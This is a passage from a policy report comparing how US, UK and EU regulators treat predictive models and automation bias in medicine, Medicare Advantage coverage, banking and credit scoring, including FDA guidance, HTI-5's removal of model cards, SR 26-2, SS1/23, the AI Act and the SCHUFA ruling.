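To meet the fourth test, FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it uses. They should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

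One of FDA's examples describes a tool that it would regulate as a device. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision is not urgent and the label explains the tool's purpose, but the doctor can't see which items from the patient's record the software used or which of them influenced the recommendation. She also can't find out how the cases were spread across sites or ethnic groups, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her patients.

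The 2026 version adds that developers should put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. This advice fits the study by Hussain and colleagues, in which physicians largely could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. But FDA's recommendations for the fourth test do not mention calibration. A doctor could learn that the patients the developers studied differed from hers without learning whether a stated probability of 20% corresponds to an actual rate of 12% at her hospital.

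A second set of American rules covered predictive tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and hospitals need a certified one to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC's HTI-1 rule gave the developers of these systems until 31 December 2024 to provide what is often called an AI model card for each predictive tool they supplied. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to see, or reach through a link, a plain-language description of the tool's output, its intended use, the uses it was not meant for, and the data used to train and test it.

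ONC proposed to abolish the model card requirement in December 2025. It cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI and, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports. ONC dropped other parts of its plan, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it did not keep the model card requirement.

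Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the model card requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, effective 28 December. Hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that developers may still have duties under FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws.

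Because the two changes overlap, a developer can now offer some risk scores without FDA review and will soon have no ONC duty to describe them. FDA's fourth test fills part of the gap, because software that relies on the exemption or on enforcement discretion still has to meet it. But FDA does not normally examine such software before sale, so a hospital may be the first to notice that the description is missing or poor.

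Neither set of rules covers language models in much detail. FDA's guidance mentions AI only as one method a developer might describe, and Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how FDA will treat medical chatbots for clinicians. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering regulating these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The discussion paper's examples range from a tool that only displays a health risk score to one that prescribes drugs by itself. FDA also acknowledges in the paper that some users may be unable to spot a wrong output.

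This ranking makes sense for direct harm, but a displayed score is not always at the safer end. If clinicians almost always follow the score, it can influence treatment nearly as much as an automatic order. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year and to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices.

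### Predicted lengths of stay in Medicare Advantage

The surviving claims over nH Predict concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its members, but federal rules also limit how Medicare Advantage plans use such predictions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued the main rule in April 2023, and it applies to coverage from January 2024. Plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

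CMS explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end payment because of the prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient's condition first. If the tool predicts 17 days, for example, the plan can use day 17 as a prompt to reassess the patient.

The word "alone" allows a cursory review. A physician who glances at the file and agrees with the predicted date has not relied on the prediction alone, even if she would have approved another week had she not seen it. Requiring staff to review each patient also doesn't remove the pressure that a target puts on them. CMS could test whether the reviews are independent by giving some reviewers a sample of files without the predicted date and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who see it.

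The rule came too late to help patients in the lawsuit whose plans had stopped paying before 2024. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in November 2024 but left them out of the rule it finalised in April 2025.

### What American regulators expect of banks

Banks have had guidance on models longer than hospitals have. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued SR 11-7, which became the standard reference on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on models. In April 2026 three federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

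SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely, for example by making reckless loans because of a bad model.

The replacement keeps many of the older ideas. Banks should test a model before using it, compare its outputs with what happened, and recalibrate or rebuild it if the two differ too much. They should do this for models they buy as well as those they build, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Hospitals need to do similar local checks on a sepsis score, but the FDA's guidance on decision support does not give them this task.

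The regulators also recognise that a sound model can be risky if people misuse it, for instance by treating a median price forecast as certain.

The two documents differ most on how to present uncertainty.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain outputs | Suggests a range instead of a single estimate, to avoid false precision | Advises users to understand and communicate a model's limitations, without mentioning ranges |
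| Questions from users | Welcomes them, but warns that users rarely question results that benefit them | Welcomes them, without that warning |
| Independent experts | Should challenge models and have enough influence to get them changed | The same |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded, along with AI agents |

The advice on ranges was one of the few places where a regulator directly addressed how to present a prediction to its reader. Now that it has been dropped, a bank could follow all of the guidance and still give its loan officers a single figure. Banks can still show an interval, and "limitations" could include a wide one.

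SR 26-2 also drops an important warning from SR 11-7, that users may question a model only when they dislike its results. JPMorgan's investment office did this the year after SR 11-7 was issued, when it distrusted the measure that showed large possible losses but not the new model that halved its reported risk. The warning did not prevent this, so the case also shows how little a warning can achieve on its own. SR 26-2 mentions conflicts of interest, but its example is a conflict between the people who build models and those who validate them.

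Under SR 26-2, banks should validate a model before its first use, but exceptions are allowed, such as for an urgent business need. A bank that makes an exception should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is sensible, but the people who call the need urgent will often be the ones who want the model quickly, as at JPMorgan, where the urgency came from a breached risk limit.

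The regulators excluded generative AI from the guidance because it is new and changing rapidly, and left banks to choose their own controls for it. If a statistical model gives a borrower a 15% chance of default and a language model turns that into a paragraph for the loan officer, the guidance covers the statistical model but not the language model. It also would not cover the confidence scores that Li and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 Turbo.

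### The British approach

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has kept a stricter approach. Its five model-risk principles, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and apply to British banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

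The principles define a model broadly enough to include systems whose outputs are in words, and they do not exclude generative AI. A British bank that used a language model to summarise credit risks would therefore find it harder to argue that it could ignore the principles.

They also say that a bank should be able to show that it understands and manages the uncertainty in its models, including by using expert judgement. Suppose a model forecasts losses of £100 million on a loan portfolio, but its data contain no recession. The bank's experts may raise the figure to £120 million, and the regulator expects the bank to document the reason and review the adjustment. The adjustment overrides the forecast for a whole portfolio, and the record lets the bank check later whether such overrides brought its forecasts closer to actual losses.

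The principles let the bank decide how large the adjustment is. They focus on how a bank controls its models, so they do not specify whether a loan officer sees a range, a score or a colour.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule on automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people have to be able to:

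- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it in any particular case
- intervene in the system or stop it

The institution that uses the system also has duties under Article 26, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A case manager who could be fired for departing from a prediction would arguably lack that authority, even if her screen had an override button.

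None of this applies yet to the tools described here, because a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to dates that vary by use.

| Use | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval | 2 August 2028 |

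The list doesn't include value at risk or credit scores for companies. A model that estimates house prices doesn't become high-risk when a lender uses it, unless it also helps to assess the borrower. A model that an insurer uses to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home isn't clearly covered, because the entry on insurance concerns the insurer's risks and prices.

It is also unclear what a company must do to keep people aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen would be cheap but would probably have little effect. A warning did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians in the knee-scan experiment, and training did not prevent errors in the Pakistani trial. If regulators accept a notice or a training certificate, companies could comply without reducing how often people follow wrong advice.

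A trial that included both correct and incorrect outputs would be better evidence, and could also show whether professionals give the outputs too little weight. Article 14 mentions only the danger of relying on a system too much, although its requirement to interpret the output correctly could cover both mistakes. A company that took the warning about over-reliance too far might discourage professionals from using predictions that are better than their own.

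### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars companies from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person by automated means alone. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

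In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that a credit agency's calculation of a probability is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, neither company might be answerable, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

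Under the judgment, an agency whose credit scores largely settle the outcome has to qualify for one of the exceptions and provide the protections that go with it, which can include a chance to have a person reconsider the case. The judgment doesn't forbid credit scores or require them to be accurate.

The court did not put a number on "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. Such close agreement between scores and decisions suggests that a bank relies strongly on the score, but does not prove it. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores, many of them may also have low incomes and large debts that would have led to refusal anyway.

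A bank could test these explanations by giving its loan officers the same files with different scores. If changing the score raised refusals from 20% to 80%, the officers would be relying heavily on it. If refusals rose only to 25%, they would be deciding most cases on other evidence. Neither result would show whether the officers believed the score was certain.

In February 2025, the same court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that a company must explain to an applicant, in terms she can understand, how it used her data to reach the result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. Such an explanation helps an applicant who wants to correct a mistake in her data, but it does not tell her how often people with the same score default.

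### Whether the rules should be lighter

The strongest argument for lighter rules is that strict rules can make outputs less informative. Under FDA's 2022 guidance, a developer could avoid device regulation by listing options without stating the probability of disease. A company with a well-calibrated estimate therefore had a reason to withhold it. Covington also notes that the guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate, which could have led developers to add poor alternatives.

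The government expects HTI-5 to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). That estimate covers the entire rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost. ONC assumes that developers will invest the savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, so hospitals may not benefit directly.

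Gonzalez and Newberger accept that FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Hospitals are poorly placed to validate scores themselves. The smaller hospitals that Brown and colleagues studied had too few patients to recalibrate a score reliably. Small hospitals are also less able than large ones to demand documents from a supplier. Commenters on HTI-5 warned that hospitals and doctors would have to check for themselves what their software can do.

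A hospital's analysts could use a model card's description of the training data to judge whether a tool suits their patients before any doctor sees it. ONC may be right that model cards have no demonstrated clinical utility, and busy doctors probably seldom read them, but that is a better argument against showing doctors the cards than against requiring developers to write them. A short card that gave the tool's calibration at several hospitals, with the base rate at each, would be more useful to analysts than a long account of the algorithm.

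There is very little evidence that any of these rules changed how professionals see or use predictions. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun, and the American changes of 2026 are too recent to judge. The best evidence comes from the written consent requirement for high-risk kidneys, which probably caused more of them to be discarded. A rule attached to a score can change decisions even if nobody misreads the score.

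After the model card requirement ends in December 2026, some developers will probably keep publishing the information and others will stop. As a modest test, researchers could compare how often the two groups' customers recalibrate, restrict or withdraw a tool. A randomized trial would be better, because the hospitals in the two groups would differ in other ways. Researchers could give some hospitals' purchasing teams a full model card and others only the sales material for the same tools, then record which tools they buy and how well those tools perform on local patients.
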